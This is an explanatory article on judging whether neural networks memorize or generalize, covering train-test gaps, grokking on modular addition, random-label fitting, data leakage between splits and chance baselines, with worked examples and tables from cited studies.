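# Detecting memorization in neural networks from their behaviour: train-test gaps and how far to trust them

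## Memorizing, generalizing and looking answers up

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the program gives the right answers on a collection of examples, but it doesn't specify how the program should reach those answers. A network can therefore get every training example right in more than one way. Memorization means getting a training example right because it was in the training data, rather than through a rule that other examples support. Generalization means getting unseen examples right through what the network learned from other examples.

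The distinction matters in practice because a network that has only memorized its training data is useless on new questions, and one that has memorized medical records may leak them. Real networks usually both memorize and generalize. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes pockets of memorization inside networks that generalize broadly.

An example consists of an input and a label, the right answer for that input. During training, the network predicts the label for each example in a batch, a formula turns the mismatch between predictions and labels into a number called the loss, and the training procedure shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model with 40 right answers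 and 10 wrong ones, which has an accuracy of 80%. To find out whether a network can do more than repeat its training answers, researchers set aside some examples from the same source before training begins. These form the held-out set, also called the test set, and are not used to adjust the weights.

In a network that chooses among a fixed list of answers, the inner layers turn the input into intermediate numbers called activations. The last layer, the readout, turns those into one raw score per answer, called a logit, and the network chooses the answer with the highest logit. To get probabilities, one raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The loss is 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, and 9.2 if it is 0.0001. Accuracy depends only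 on which logit is highest, so two networks with the same accuracy can have very different losses.

### Addition modulo 113

Addition with wrap-around is a good test case because the rule is well known and every possible question fits in a small file. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) explain it in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* with the example of a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

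Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of testing networks on such tables in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on part of an operation table and had them fill in the blanks. The network receives each number as a separate symbol rather than as digits, so nothing in the symbols shows that 58 follows 57. It has to learn the numbers' properties from the equations in which they occur.

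*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses the version with 113 as its main experiment. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, 30% (3,830) are used for training and the other 8,939 form the held-out set. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind today's language models, and its readout turns 128 activations into 113 logits. Each answer from 0 to 112 is correct for exactly 113 pairs, so guessing without looking at the input gives a chance accuracy of 1/113, or 0.885%. A network that spread its probability evenly over the answers would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.73.

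Suppose one program stores the 3,830 training answers in a table and guesses for any other pair, while a second adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Both score 100% on the training pairs. On the 8,939 held-out pairs, the first gets about 79 right by chance and the second gets them all right. The networks of Nanda and colleagues resembled the first program and then the second. Their training accuracy reached 100% early while test accuracy stayed low, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. This late jump is called grokking.

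### Why perfect training accuracy proves so little

The 3,830 training answers leave 8,939 blanks, and each blank could hold any of 113 numbers. So 113^8,939 completed tables agree with the training data, a number with more than 18,000 digits. Addition is one of those tables, and a perfect training score cannot distinguish it from the others.

If networks were in practice too limited to fit arbitrary data, a good fit would be a sign of real regularity. Classical learning theory gave some reason to expect such a limit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs the argument that if the functions a network can effectively reach were simple, training on meaningless labels should leave a high training error.

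Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this to the test in a paper that appeared at a 2017 conference. They took two standard image collections, replaced every training label with one drawn by lot, and trained ordinary image networks without changing the training settings. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes; ImageNet has 1,281,167 in 1,000 classes. For one network on each collection, trained without the usual measures against overfitting, the results were:

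| Image set | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR10, a network that can recognize a ship and one that has learned nothing about ships score the same on their training data. The networks easily fit even images of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any assignment of numbers to *n* inputs of *d* entries each. For the modular-addition network's 3,830 training pairs, each written as 226 zeros and ones, that is 7,886 weights. The network has 131,072 weights going into and out of its hidden layer, so a lack of capacity could not have forced it to learn addition.

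### Three kinds of task

A network can only fit random labels by memorizing them, because they contain no pattern to learn. Most data are less clear-cut. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind proposed a useful way to sort them while trying to work out how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play.

In a pure memorization task, earlier examples are no more help with new ones than knowing the base rates. The researchers give an example from basketball, where knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help much in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. If half the athletes on a list played baseball, "baseball" would be a sensible guess for a new name, and studying the list further would not improve the guess. In a generalization task, seen examples support rules that carry over to unseen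 ones. Memorization with rules of thumb lies between the two. For example, adding "s" works for most English plurals, but the plurals of words like "child" have to be memorized individually.

This sorting relies on a distinction between two kinds of feature. A microfeature, such as "this is Michael Jordan", is so specific to one input that it is of little use for any other. A macrofeature describes something many inputs share, and may help with new cases if it is relevant to the answer. "First name is George" is a macrofeature, but it is nearly useless for predicting an athlete's sport. On this account, a pure memorization task has no relevant macrofeatures, which also limits what anyone can hope to find inside a network that solves it.

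In modular addition, a macrofeature may not be relevant on its own. "The pair is (100, 50)" is a microfeature, while "The first number is 100" is a macrofeature that 113 pairs share. Alone, this macrofeature doesn't help predict the answer, because every answer comes up exactly once as the second number runs from 0 to 112. Only a feature that combines both numbers can narrow the answer down.

Few real tasks require only memorization or only generalization. The Google DeepMind team chose recalling athletes' sports as a task close to pure memorization, but the last fragment of a name alone predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) treat a mixture of the two as normal, as in English, where "jumped" follows a rule and "went" has to be memorized.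 In their mathematical model, a label follows a rule with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from a coin flip, which makes it an isolated fact. Half of the coin flips agree with the rule by chance, so if ε is 0.2, a network that learned the rule but none of the facts would score 90% on its training data, while one that also stored the facts would score 100%. Both networks could be perfect on new examples of the rule. Farné and colleagues therefore measure two error rates, one on the training examples with random labels and one on new inputs that follow the rule, and aim for both to be low in the same network.

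Knowing that a task has a simple rule doesn't show that a network learned it. Power and colleagues trained networks on several operations, including *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97. On this one, the networks never generalized within the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table to learn from. They memorized the training answers as if they were random. The kind of task shows what a network did only when the labels really are random, because any training accuracy well above the base rate must then come from memorization.

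### What "it is a lookup table" can mean

People often describe a memorizing network as a lookup table, meaning a stored list of input-answer pairs with no answers for inputs outside the list. Used loosely, the term also fits networks that generalize, because any function on finitely many inputs can be written as a table. For example, a table with 12,769 rows exactly reproduces a flawless modular adder. The Google DeepMind team makes the same point about single neurons. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, it can always be written as a list of athletes with a number beside each, and the network as a sum of such lists.

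Philosophers of mind know the problem from thought experiments about machines that converse by looking up their replies in a table. If only inputs and outputs mattered, a complete table would count as the same computation as whatever it copies. Most theorists reject that conclusion, according to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026).

The claim is therefore meaningful only if it is about how the network produces its answers or what it does outside the training set. These are separate properties, because a method that answers from stored examples can still generalize. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) name two textbook memorizers, the lookup table and the nearest-neighbour method. The nearest-neighbour method stores all its examples and gives a new input the label of the closest ones, yet it can generalize well. A network that Chatterjee built from lookup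 tables in 2018 also memorized its training examples and was competitive on new ones.

Since *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, a program for modular addition could store the 3,830 training answers and use a single rule, that order makes no difference, when it looks a pair up. With a random split, roughly 2,660 of the 8,939 held-out pairs appear in the training set with the same two numbers in reverse order. The program would therefore score about 30% on the held-out set, some 34 times chance accuracy, without doing any addition.

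A literal table also stores its entries separately, so adding a row doesn't change the others. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested whether networks trained on random labels behave this way by counting how often a network must see each image before it gets 95% of the training set right. If the networks stored each label separately, the count should not depend on the number of unrelated images, but it fell as the set grew. Their fitted curve gives about 59 showings per image for 3,125 images and about 36 for the full 50,000. Larger sets also mean more weight updates per epoch, which might have explained the drop, but it persisted when they scaled the training settings to keep the number of updates per epoch roughly constant, so these networks do not store arbitrary labels separately.

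Claims about what a network does outside its training set need behavioural evidence, which comes from its inputs and outputs alone. To show how the network produces its answers, researchers need mechanistic evidence from its weights and activations, including the effects of changing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves "mechanistic" for work that intervenes on the network's internals and so supports claims about cause and effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates what information the activations encode from whether the network uses it. Behavioural tests are much easier to run, since they require only running the network and having a list of right answers. But they can miss differences in how models work, because two models with identical behaviour may compute their answers in radically different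 ways (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

We can test a network on all 12,769 inputs for modular addition, but we still can't tell from its answers alone whether it adds or looks them up in a complete table, because both methods give the same answers. The held-out test is informative because the network saw only 3,830 of the answers in training. It cannot have copied the other 8,939, so if it gets them right, it must have worked them out from the ones it saw.

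## How to measure the train-test gap

The train-test gap is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on the held-out set. Researchers also compute it as held-out loss minus training loss. In both cases, a positive gap means the model performs worse on unseen data. Most errors in measuring the gap come from how the experimenter split the examples, and some come from measuring performance differently on the two sets.

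### Taking the measurement

The experimenter should split the data into training and test parts before any training. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a study of addition modulo 97, one fixed shuffle divides the 9,409 pairs in half, and every run uses the same halves. Anything the experimenter calculates from the data, such as the average brightness used to rescale images, should come from the training part alone. Kapoor and Narayanan list preprocessing and feature selection on both parts together as forms of leakage, in a catalogue that *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) reproduces.

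Held-out examples also become less useful for measuring the gap once someone uses them to choose settings. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used held-out accuracy to pick a configuration for addition modulo 31, then drew 20 new splits and sets of starting weights for the runs they reported. The more common solution is to set aside a third group of examples, a validation set, for choosing settings.

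After training, the same code should score the training and held-out sets with the network in evaluation mode. This mode disables dropout, for example, which switches off a random share of activations at each training step to reduce overfitting. The training accuracy printed during an epoch is often measured with dropout on and averaged over weights that were still changing, so it can be lower than the held-out accuracy, which gives a negative gap.

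The training and test sets also need to be prepared in the same way. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) studied networks that sort malicious programs into families using pictures of their bytes, wrapped into rows of pixels. On one collection, accuracy averaged 96.8% when the training and test pictures had the same row width and 76.3% when the widths differed, although the bytes were unchanged.

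The timing of the measurement also matters. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, trained networks on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. In five runs with a training method called Muon, test accuracy passed 95% but was later below that level at between 137 and 321 of the regular checks, falling as low as 16.27%. In one failure that they replayed, training accuracy fell from 100% to 21.12% and test accuracy from 100% to 19.04%. The gap was then only about two points, so experimenters should report both accuracies as well as the difference. Setting a rule for choosing the checkpoint before the runs prevents them from picking a flattering one.

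A single run is one draw from a range of possible gaps, because the starting weights and the order of examples are random. Repeating the run with other seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices, shows how wide the range is. When Larson and Leach compared two ways of splitting a collection of Android programs, three seeds gave a difference of 2.85 ± 4.75 points, which is compatible with no difference. Ten seeds gave 3.65 ± 1.00. (Both are 95% intervals.)

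In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) report a train-test gap along with everything needed to judge it. They trained networks to find tumours in prostate tissue, using 15 splits that kept each patient's images together. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a network scores a random tumour image higher than a random healthy one.

| Images | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap | AUROC gap |
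|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained slides | 90.1 ± 1.2 | 83.9 ± 3.9 | 6.2 ± 4.4 | 5.0 ± 1.4 |
| Infrared | 87.6 ± 2.1 | 76.4 ± 5.0 | 11.2 ± 5.6 | 11.5 ± 3.2 |

The intervals for the two accuracy gaps overlap, so the accuracy gaps alone are weak evidence that the infrared networks overfit more, but the AUROC intervals don't overlap. If each run has both a training and a test score, it is best to subtract within each run and compute the interval from the differences, since the two scores may rise and fall together.

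### When accuracy and loss disagree

Accuracy can be perfect while the loss is high. Suppose a network for addition modulo 113 gives the right answer a probability of 0.9% and each of the other 112 answers slightly less. Its accuracy is 100%, but its loss is 4.71, almost the same as the 4.73 of a network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that a network with perfect training accuracy can have any training loss between zero and the loss of an even spread.

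Training loss can stay nearly flat while held-out accuracy improves, so someone watching only the loss could wrongly conclude that learning has stopped. In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, training loss stayed near 1.5 and varied by less than 8% over a stretch of 7,500 updates. During that stretch, training accuracy was 100% and held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a network is in its wrong answers. Two networks can both score at chance on the held-out pairs of the modulo-113 table, one because it spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers and the other because it is sure of a false answer. The first network's loss is 4.73. If the second gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion, its loss is 20.7. A held-out loss far above 4.73 therefore means that the network is confidently wrong rather than guessing.

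A few examples can also dominate an average loss. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 99 examples and 0.0001 on the hundredth, its accuracy is 99% and its mean loss is 0.10, of which 90% comes from the single mistake. If a network makes fewer mistakes on the test set but becomes more confident in those that remain, the loss gap can widen while the accuracy gap shrinks.

Very small losses are hard to compute accurately. Janati and colleagues recorded training losses near 0.00000015, which is about the gap between 1 and the next larger number that single precision can represent. They found that the standard loss calculation produces faulty weight updates at such levels, and that a more careful formula prevented the collapses in their main experiments. For measurement alone, double precision avoids most of the problem.

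### What counts as chance

A test accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what accuracy guessing would give. In the running example, uniform guessing gets about 79 of the 8,939 held-out pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of √(8,939 × (1/113) × (112/113)), or about 8.9. Guessing scores within 1.96 standard deviations of the average about 95% of the time, so a test accuracy from about 0.69% to 1.08% is compatible with chance.

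A network can score outside that range and still fail on nearly every new sum. One with 107 right answers, for example, has a test accuracy of only 1.2%, even though that is more than three standard deviations above chance.

Memorizing networks can also score below the range. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained transformers on 20% of the modulo-113 table and tested them when they first got every training pair right. On held-out pairs whose reverse was also held out, the median accuracy was 0.06%, about a fifteenth of chance. One possible reason is that a network that reuses the answer from a training pair with a number in the same place will always be wrong. For example, the answer to (100, 50) is 37, and no other pair that starts with 100 or ends with 50 has that answer.

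Uniform guessing is the wrong baseline when some answers are more common than others. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* tests classifiers on doctors' notes, and in one subset 132 of 199 notes describe no adverse event. A program that always answers "no" scores 66% on that subset, while a coin flip scores 50%. This majority-class baseline should use the most common answer in the training set. In modular addition, it does slightly worse than uniform guessing on the held-out set. Each answer is correct for exactly 113 input pairs, so the most common answer in the training set is the least common in the held-out set.

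The baseline can also change with the split. When Larson and Leach removed near-copies from one malware collection, the largest class grew from 12.9% to 29.4% of the test set. So they also reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class so that each counts equally, whatever its size.

A permutation test accounts for some answers being more common than others, without needing a formula. The experimenter keeps the network's held-out predictions fixed, shuffles the true answers among the held-out examples, counts the matches, and repeats this thousands of times. If 10 of 9,999 shuffles match the predictions at least as well as the true order does, the *p*-value is (10 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0011. The test assumes that the examples are independent. If each patient has several recordings, all with the same label, the experimenter should shuffle labels between patients rather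 than between recordings.

### Leaks between the two sets

None of these calculations helps if the held-out set contains exact or near copies of training examples. The network can get these right by memorization, which raises test accuracy and shrinks the gap. If a share *L* of the test set has a copy in the training set, the measured accuracy is *L* times the accuracy on those examples plus (1 − *L*) times the accuracy on the rest.

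*Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) gives both accuracies for a collection of product photographs from the web. A random split of the filenames left 60.5% of test images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set. The network's accuracy was 43.8% on those images and 28.7% on the others. The formula gives 37.8% for the whole test set, about nine points higher than the accuracy on images without a copy in the training set.

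Larson and Leach measured the same effect on seven malware collections. They compared an ordinary random split with one in which no group of near-identical pictures had members on both sides. For a standard image network called ResNet-50, the test accuracies in per cent were:

| Collection | Random split | No copies across the split | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 99.61 | 99.11 | 0.49 ± 0.57 |
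| Dumpware10 | 97.98 | 96.69 | 1.30 ± 1.44 |
| AndroDex | 96.31 | 92.66 | 3.65 ± 1.00 |
| Virus-MNIST | 92.30 | 87.05 | 5.25 ± 2.03 |
| MaleVis | 96.40 | 90.28 | 6.12 ± 2.45 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.73 | 70.28 | 8.44 ± 1.93 |
| MOTIF | 63.43 | 52.91 | 10.52 ± 2.23 |

Removing copies also leaves fewer training images, which could lower accuracy by itself. To test this, the researchers kept the copy-free test set and put the extra copies of training images back into training. On the five collections with a clear drop, accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the copy-free result. The drop therefore comes from test images that have a copy in training.

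The amount of overlap between training and test sets doesn't predict how much it inflates test accuracy. About a third of the test images in Malimg, a malware dataset, had a near-copy in training, yet removing the copies barely lowered accuracy, presumably because the malware families are easy to tell apart anyway. The only way to find out how much the overlap matters is to remove the copies and measure accuracy again.

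Even after repeated program files had been removed from MalNet-Tiny, 14.9% of its test images were pixel-identical to a training image, because two files can differ in a version number and still produce the same picture. Drawing a new random split doesn't get rid of the copies either. In RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, 35.19% of the test set and 35.38% of the validation set have a counterpart in training, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), so the copies are spread evenly through the collection.

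Grouping copies before the split, then assigning each whole group to either training or test, prevents grouped copies from appearing on both sides. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) reduces each image to a 64-bit fingerprint that is nearly the same for similar images, and groups images whose fingerprints differ from a central image's in at most 6 bits. With a random split, 75% of its test images would have another member of their group in training, compared with none under the grouped split.

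Records from the same person cause a similar leak even when no two records look alike. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* tests classifiers that detect depression from short segments of brain recordings. AUROC was 0.9996 when segments were split at random and 0.939 when all of each person's segments were kept on the same side of the split. Another classifier was trained only to recognize individuals, without seeing any diagnosis. Looking up the diagnosis of the person it named gave a perfect score per person, so recognizing people and remembering their diagnoses is enough to explain the inflated result. The 0.939 suggests that there is a real signal too.

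The effect can be larger. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 between estimated and true blood pressure when one person's records could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.29 to 0.37 when they could not. The effect can also be negligible, as in the study of doctors' notes, where 18 of 217 test notes came from patients with other notes in the training set. Leaving them out raised the scores slightly, by less than the margin of error.

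Whether having the same people in the training and test sets counts as a leak depends on the task. Recognizing a new person's gestures requires different people in the two sets, while identifying which of 52 known pigs produced a recording requires the same pigs in both, but with new recordings in the test set. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of measurements over time, in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*. In 24 datasets the split breaks one of these requirements, and in another 17 at least one test recording is identical to a training recording. For 65 datasets, the archive doesn't include enough information to check whether the sources are separate.

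Leakage may not explain all of the drop in score after a stricter split. In a case study for *bioLeak* (2026), a software package that checks for leaks in biomedical data, explicit leaks accounted for 47% of the difference between a careless and a careful analysis. The rest came from other choices about the split and the features. Test questions that appear in a language model's training text are also leaks, and they are harder to trace.

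### Overlap as a measuring tool

An experimenter can also deliberately create overlap between the training and validation sets, to see what a network has kept from individual examples. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained six small networks to tell pullovers from coats in 2,000 images with their true labels. Each validation image was a training image with 5% or 10% of its pixels shuffled, so it kept much of the detail specific to that image as well as the features that mark its class.

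The test works on the 16 activations in the last hidden layer. Chaibub Neto fitted a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to the activations for the original images and their true labels, then scored it on the activations for the altered images. The next step was to shuffle the labels, fit a new forest, and score it on the altered images against the same shuffled labels, 100 times over. A forest that has learned shuffled labels can beat 50% only by recognizing individual images. Comparing the two scores gives four possible readings:

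| Score with shuffled labels | Score with true labels | Chaibub Neto's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Higher still | Memorized and learned |
| Above 50% | In the same range | Memorized only |
| About 50% | Above 50% | Learned only |
| About 50% | About 50% | Neither |

All six networks had both memorized and learned by this standard. Dropout and extra layers reduced memorization. The networks with convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, seemed to memorize more than the others, but they did better on new images. As a check, shuffling all the pixels lowered both scores to about 50%.

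The scores depend on how many pixels the experimenter shuffles, so Chaibub Neto recommends using them only to compare networks. When random noise replaced the images, the method again classified the networks as having both memorized and learned, although their accuracy on new noise stayed around 50%. Noise contains no rule that links it to the labels, so in the sense used here those networks had only memorized. The shuffled-label score shows that the activations contain enough detail to recognize an image, but the network may not have used that detail to choose its answer. The method can supplement an ordinary held-out set but can't replace it.

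### A table that ignores order

A random split of modular addition data also leaks some test answers into the training set, because it treats (100, 50) and (50, 100) as different examples. The program described earlier, which looks up each pair in either order, therefore gets about 30% of held-out sums right. The calculation that follows is the author's own example, not a published result.

Test accuracy well above chance doesn't rule out a table. If a held-out pair has two different numbers, the reversed pair is in the training set with a probability of 30.0%, because the training set contains 3,830 of the 12,768 other pairs. About 8,860 held-out pairs have two different numbers, so the program finds roughly 2,658 answers in its table by looking up the reversed pair. It guesses on the remaining 6,281 and gets about 56 of them right. The total of 2,714 is 30.4% of the held-out set, almost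 300 standard deviations above chance.

The program does better the more of the table it has stored:

| Share of pairs used for training | Held-out accuracy of the order-blind table | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.5% | 79.5 |
| 30% | 30.4% | 69.6 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0 |
| 80% | 79.5% | 20.5 |
| 95% | 94.2% | 5.8 |

At 95%, a program that cannot add has a gap that many people would accept as good generalization.

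Real networks can behave partly like this program. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained transformers on 20% of the modulo-113 table. When the networks first reached perfect training accuracy, their accuracy was 28% on held-out pairs whose reverse was in the training set and 0.06% on the others. Overall held-out accuracy was therefore about 5.7%, more than six times chance. With 33% of the table for addition modulo 61, most runs soon got 90% of the reversed pairs right. Overall held-out accuracy was then around 30%, long before the networks could solve pairs they had not seen in either order.

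A network's design can make it unable to distinguish (100, 50) from (50, 100). The network in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) first adds the internal codes of the two numbers together, so storing the answer for one order also stores it for the other. By contrast, *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that an ordinarily trained network did not follow the rule that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, even on its training data, until it grokked. Comparing a network's answers to both orders is a quick way to check whether it treats them the same.

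Test answers can leak through reversed pairs, which are easy to miss. To keep a model from memorizing pairs, *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) shuffles all 9,409 ordered pairs for addition modulo 97 and puts half in the training set and half in the test set. The sets share no ordered pair, but a lookup table that ignores order would still score about 50% on the test set, because about half the test pairs appear reversed in the training set.

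The experimenter can fix this design flaw by splitting the data by unordered pair, so that (100, 50) and (50, 100) always go in the same set. The reverse of a held-out pair is then never in training, so the order-blind table's accuracy on held-out pairs falls back to 1/113.

The stricter split leaves the network with fewer different sums to learn from. In the running example, 3,830 training pairs drawn at random cover about 3,260 unordered pairs, but only about 1,930 if both orders of a pair always stay on the same side of the split. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan made this change for addition modulo 61 and kept 33% of the table for training, the one network they tried did not generalize within 15,000 updates. With 55%, which restored the number of different sums, all ten runs ended with at least 98.9% held-out accuracy. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) describes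 a similar pattern for addition modulo 53. With only one order of each pair in the data, test accuracy peaked at 85%, but the network generalized when the training share rose from 50% to 80%. A fair comparison should therefore match the number of unordered training pairs.

For a network already trained on a random split, the experimenter can restrict scoring to the 6,281 or so held-out pairs whose reverse was not in training. Independent guesses would get about 56 of these right, and any accuracy from 0.65% to 1.12% is compatible with chance. If the network always gives the same answer to both orders of a pair, its guesses are not independent, and the range widens to about 0.56% to 1.21%.

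## What perfect training accuracy with chance test accuracy shows

The clearest behavioural sign of memorization is perfect training accuracy with chance accuracy on the held-out set, as happened when Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels. At face value, this means that the weights hold information specific to the training examples and that no useful rule affects the output. It doesn't show whether the network stores each example separately or contains a rule that its readout doesn't use. A broken test can produce the same two accuracies, so the experimenter should rule that out first.

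### Checking the test

Wrong test labels are the simplest fault. Suppose someone tests a flawless program for addition modulo 113 but shuffles the held-out pairs and then accidentally shifts the column of correct answers down one row. The program will score about 1/113, the same as guessing. In a forum thread titled *Low Validation Score on Pretrained Alexnet from Pytorch models for ImageNet 2012*, a user reports that an image network that should have worked was scoring badly. When the user opened the images, the first one showed a snake, but the label file listed a goldfish. With the right label file, the network's accuracy was 56.5%.

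Preprocessing can also differ between training and testing. A change in row width lowered the accuracy of Larson and Leach's malware classifiers by about 20 points. A bigger mismatch, such as pixel values from 0 to 1 in training but 0 to 255 in testing, can push activations far outside their usual range and leave accuracy near chance.

A good control is to send some training examples through the test pipeline. The experimenter saves a few hundred of them in the format of the test set, then loads, preprocesses and scores them with the test code. A network with perfect training accuracy should get nearly all of them right. If it doesn't, the pipeline is faulty and the test accuracy is meaningless. The control can't find errors in the test labels, because it uses the training labels. To find those, the experimenter has to compare some test examples with their labels by hand, or score another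 model that does well on the same task.

The control also can't detect a test set that comes from a different source. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new sentence pairs from the same source as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as a doctor visiting a lawyer and a lawyer visiting a doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where chance was 50%. The copies near zero behaved as if a sentence implied any other sentence made from its words, a shortcut that gives the wrong answer on all of these pairs. These copies still generalized well to new pairs from the training source, so their low scores aren't evidence of memorization. If the source of a test set is in doubt, it is safest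 to hold out part of the training data and train again.

### When the answers follow a rule but have the wrong names

Accuracy can also miss a rule because it only counts exact matches. Suppose an image network with ten classes always answers "true class plus one", so that it calls a ship (class 8) a truck (class 9) and a truck an aeroplane (class 0). Its accuracy is zero, but anyone who knows about the shift can undo it and recover every right answer. A likely cause is that the training and test files list the classes in different orders.

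A confusion matrix shows this clearly. It has a row for each true class and a column for each answer, and each cell counts the examples with that combination. Accuracy is the share of examples on the diagonal. For the plus-one network, the diagonal is empty and each row has all its examples in a single cell off the diagonal. For a network that guesses, the examples are scattered across each row. *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison* (2011) calls an empty diagonal "perfect misclassification" and notes that overall accuracy is then zero however the errors are distributed.

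With many classes, it is easier to compute a single number, the mutual information between true classes and answers. It measures how much knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the true class:

I = Σ p(true, answer) × log₂ [p(true, answer) / (p(true) × p(answer))]

The sum runs over all cells of the confusion matrix. If the ten classes are equally common, the plus-one network fills ten cells with a probability of 0.1 each, and each cell contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.01), or 0.332 bits. The total is 3.32 bits, the same as for a network that is always right. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) warns against judging accuracy by measures of this kind because they can be high when accuracy is low, but they are useful here for that same reason.

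Mutual information can make random guesses look informative when the sample is small. *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) explains that renaming the classes doesn't change mutual information, but that two unrelated sets of labels have a mutual information of zero only when the sample is infinitely large. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, random guesses would give a negligible 0.006 bits or so. On the 8,939 held-out pairs of the modulo-113 table, they would give about 1.1 bits out of a possible 6.8, which someone could mistake for evidence that the network had learned part of the rule. The experimenter should therefore shuffle the true answers many times, as in the permutation test described earlier, and subtract the average mutual information of the shuffled versions from the measured value.

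Another option is to use half of the test set to find the best one-to-one translation from the network's answers to the true classes, then score the translated answers on the other half, where the plus-one network would get 100%.

### What the network must have stored

If the test is sound and the network's answers carry no information about the true classes, the network has memorized its training examples. If the training labels are random, we can also calculate the minimum amount of information it stored. When a network fits random labels on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, running it on those images recovers every label. The images themselves contain no information about the labels, and each label carries log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits. The weights must therefore contain at least 166,000 bits about the labels, or about 21 kilobytes.

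This calculation doesn't depend on how the network stores the labels. One way to learn more about the storage is to look at how memorizing networks respond to images they have never seen.

### Twenty networks with the same random labels

Attri and Guth trained three groups of 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The first group had the true labels. The second had random labels, the same for all 20 networks. The third had images made of random pixels, so the labels had nothing to do with the images. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights.

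For each image, the researchers measured how uncertain the networks were and how much they disagreed. Uncertainty was the entropy of a network's predicted probabilities, scaled from 0 for complete certainty to 10 for an even spread over the ten classes. Disagreement was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy of the 20 networks' average prediction minus the average of their 20 entropies. On the same scale, it is 0 if all the networks are certain of the same class or all spread their probability evenly, and about 8.9 if each network is certain of a class picked at random.

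With true labels, disagreement between the networks stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks diverged for a while during training, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, their confidence and disagreement both kept rising, while their accuracy stayed near chance. The contrast was even stronger with random pixels, where the networks disagreed on test images about as much as if they had guessed independently at random.

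For random labels on natural images, disagreement stayed somewhat below that level, so these networks may have had something in common. But Attri and Guth caution that the comparison is not a test of independence. They also mention further experiments in which a test image's predicted label was uniformly distributed across starting weights, which suggests the networks had little in common.

Two simple accounts of memorization predict something else. A network that worked as a lookup table would have no entry for a new image, so it would most naturally give every class equal probability. The networks would then be very uncertain but would not disagree. If all 20 networks instead followed a nearest-neighbour rule and judged similarity in the same way, they would confidently give the same answers and be right only 10% of the time.

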